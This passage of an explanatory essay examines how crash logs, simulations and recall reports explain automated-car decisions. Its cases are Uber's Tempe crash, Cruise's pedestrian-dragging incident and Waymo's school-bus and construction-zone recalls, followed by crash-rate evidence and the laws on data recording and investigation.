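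The delay increased the braking needed to stop in time from moderate to extreme. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 19.9 metres per second and was about 48 metres away, so it needed to brake at about 4 metres per second squared. At 1.2 seconds, it was about 22 metres away and needed about 8.4. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7, and had programmed the car not to brake hard if that would make a crash less severe but not prevent it. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

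This account comes from the log and Uber's description of its software. Two companies ran simulations to examine whether better software would have saved the woman. Volvo, which built the car, simulated the emergency braking system that Uber had switched off. The system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

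Uber replayed the scene with software from September 2018, which detected her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber had made several changes since the crash, including keeping an object's history after reclassifying it, allowing for people who cross away from a crosswalk, and removing the one-second suppression of braking. The replay tested these changes together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Running the old software with only the change to object history would have been closer to an ablation.

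The NTSB instead determined that the probable cause was the human operator looking at her phone rather than the road, and it listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. This is consistent with the log, which shows why the software failed to brake, because the NTSB also had to explain why the operator didn't.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car hit her, stopped, and then drove on, dragging her for about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause and included the technical review in a filing with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The public version is redacted, as Koopman (2024) notes, and most of the description of the planning software is missing.

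Exponent's engineers went through the log frame by frame and found that the software had tracked the pedestrian correctly until the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The software had also predicted her path and the Nissan's, but it hadn't accounted for a possible collision between them. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact. Exponent calculated that the command to brake had to come by that moment to prevent the impact. The car began to brake 0.25 seconds before it hit her. The log shows this late braking, but the conclusion that the car probably couldn't have avoided her is based on stopping distances.

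The dragging has a clearer explanation. The software used the pedestrian's last tracked position to decide where on the car the impact had occurred. Only her raised leg had been in view of the laser sensors, so the software placed her at the side of the car, although she was in front of it. It therefore began a manoeuvre to pull over to the outermost lane, instead of the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it moved off to find a place to stop.

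On this account, the dragging required both errors. With the correct impact location, the car would have made an emergency stop, and with a correct map, it should have detected that it was already in an acceptable place to stop. Engineers can work this out without a new experiment because the response to a collision follows written rules. They can also tell from these rules that the software's trouble classifying the pedestrian in the last second made no difference, because the software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian when choosing its response.

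The car finally stopped because one of its rear wheels was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. The pedestrian's legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them. An observer who saw only the video might have concluded that the car stopped because of her.

A log is also of little use to a regulator who doesn't see it. According to the law firm that investigated Cruise's conduct, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. In their first meetings with regulators, Cruise's representatives didn't mention it. They relied on a video to show it, but connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing the whole video. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later.

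### Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026

A manufacturer that recalls a vehicle or its software in the United States has to describe the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For an automated car, this description can amount to an explanation of a driving decision. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, gave such an explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), after its cars had illegally passed school buses that were letting children on or off.

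The cars correctly slowed or stopped for a bus but then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo's software includes features that keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. These features had not caused this problem until an August 2025 software release changed how the car predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was blocking the bus, and it prioritized not blocking the bus over staying still. Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

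The explanation is specific enough to test. If the false "blocking" judgement was the main cause and the update removed it, violations should have become rare. But *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that bus cameras in Austin, Texas, continued to record them. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times) reports that most of the violations happened after the company said the fix was in place.

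This suggests that Waymo's explanation was incomplete, or that the update didn't fully remove the cause. It doesn't mean that the update made things worse, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while NHTSA could draw on a much longer period after the fix. Judging that would require comparing the number of violations per encounter with a school bus before and after the update.

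One later case had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a question to a remote employee: "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes this exchange, based on the NTSB's preliminary findings. To a bystander, this violation would have looked just like the earlier ones, and only the record of the exchange shows that a human error contributed to it.

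Waymo's account of why its cars entered motorway construction zones at speed is less precise. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. On 18 May 2026, for example, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Engineers could distinguish the two causes by replaying each log with the zone correctly marked. If the car still enters the zone in the replay, the software's priorities are wrong.

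Waymo's update changed both recognition and priorities, and made the cars slow down where they detected a possible construction zone. A broad fix makes sense for safety, but we can't tell from its success or failure which cause was responsible. The problem returned in October and November 2026, when Waymo's cars entered closed motorway lanes another 11 times, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. California then barred the cars from its motorways, and Waymo stopped driving on motorways in the rest of the country.

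Two other recalls show more clearly that a car can recognize something and still respond wrongly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes software that could detect a flooded lane on a fast road and slow the car without stopping it. In the other case, a car stopped correctly at a police officer's signal. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car drove on and collided with another vehicle. Tiền Phong reports that the software hadn't retained the instruction while the officer was out of view. A list of the features the car observed when it drove on would not have included the officer.

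### What a log can show about a learned policy

These explanations were possible because the software had stages with readable outputs, such as "bicycle" or "side impact". Much of the behaviour of Uber's and Cruise's cars also followed rules that engineers had written by hand. Cruise used a neural network to predict the movements of other road users, which is a different task from choosing the car's actions. The two Waymo recall reports on school buses and construction zones don't describe how the company trained the software that chooses the car's actions.

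Waymo has said publicly that it uses reinforcement learning in simulation to train its driving software. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu and colleagues at Waymo combined reinforcement learning with imitation of human drivers, and the combination failed less often in difficult simulated scenes than imitation alone. Neither disclosure shows how far a particular manoeuvre on the road comes from trial and error, imitation or hand-written rules. The crashes and recalls above are therefore evidence about automated cars, but not specifically about agents trained by reinforcement learning.

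If a single network turned observations directly into actions, as in highway-env, its log would be harder to interpret because it would contain only the 25 numbers the agent received and the action it took, not what the agent predicted. But an investigator could feed the recorded observation back into the same version of the policy, mask or change one feature, and see whether the action changes. If the agent had memory, the investigator would also need the preceding observations or the memory's contents. This test covers only one decision and doesn't show whether a different action would have prevented the crash.

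Some experimental driving systems also produce explanations in words. In 2023, the British developer Wayve demonstrated LINGO-1, a language model that comments on a car's driving. A sentence such as "I'm slowing down for the cyclist" can be plausible without describing what caused the car to slow down, because the model may have learned what people usually say in such scenes. An investigator can test the explanation by removing the cyclist from a simulated copy of the scene and checking whether the car still slows down.

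### The track record

The case for trusting a car without understanding its decisions rests on its crash rate. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., *Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities up to January 2025. The driverless cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries, 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians, and 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. Waymo itself later claimed reductions of 80 percent for all injury crashes and 91 percent for serious ones, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

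These differences are too large to dismiss as chance, but the study has limits. Waymo employees wrote it. Many minor crashes by human drivers are never reported to the police, so the comparison for injuries of any severity depends on an estimate of how many go unreported. The distance, 56.7 million miles, is also too short for firm conclusions about deaths. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one over that distance.

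The record also covers only the software that was in use at the time. The study ended seven months before the release that made Waymo's cars drive past school buses. The fleet drove roughly 17 million miles in the two months when that release was in wide use, based on the NHTSA (2025) figure of about two million miles a week. School cameras and Waymo's own monitoring revealed the fault. Crash statistics would not have revealed it, because Waymo reported no collisions from it.

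Comparing a car with a human driver is harder still for a single crash. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, and she suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14. The car's speeds were measured, but the estimate for the human depends on assumptions about how fast people react. The comparison also starts only when the child appeared, and a careful driver might already have been going more slowly with children and double-parked cars around. According to Blad, NHTSA is investigating how the car is meant to behave near schools, including whether it keeps to speed limits.

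The public is much less confident in self-driving cars than one might expect from the crash figures. In an American Automobile Association survey in early 2025, 13 percent of US drivers said they would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, up from 9 percent a year earlier, and about six in ten said they were afraid to. This doesn't necessarily mean the public misjudges the risk, because the survey covered self-driving vehicles in general, while the crash figures come from one company in a few cities. Someone could reasonably trust a Waymo in Phoenix but not a new company's car in the snow.

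### What the law requires

Existing rules mostly require companies to record data, report crashes or argue that a system is safe. They rarely require them to explain a particular decision the system made.

In the United States, an NHTSA order requires companies to report certain crashes. Waymo told the agency about the Santa Monica collision on the day it happened and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). California law also requires an automated car to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. Those 30 seconds would cover the whole sequence in the Tempe table, but sensor data alone wouldn't show how the software had classified the woman.

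Recall reports come closer to an explanation because they have to describe the defect. The form also has a space for the cause, but it is empty in both the school bus and construction zone reports. Waymo's disclosures about the cause appear in the description of the defect. NHTSA can demand more during an investigation, as it did in December 2025 with a list of questions about the school buses.

UN Regulation 157, administered by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires cars with automated lane keeping to record when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. These records help establish whether the human or the software was driving, but not why the software braked. UNECE negotiators have also drafted a broader regulation that relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that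 a system is acceptably safe.

The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. It requires manufacturers to document their safety concept, run a safety management system, record data and report on the vehicles once they are in use. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions, but that right applies to areas such as credit and employment, not to a car's manoeuvres.

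Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It allows the government to demand information from the companies responsible and to appoint inspectors who investigate incidents, much as the NTSB does. The government planned to bring the full system into force in 2027. An inspector with these powers could obtain the log of a crash. If a learned policy chose the action, the inspector would also need access to the policy itself, to change its inputs and run it again.
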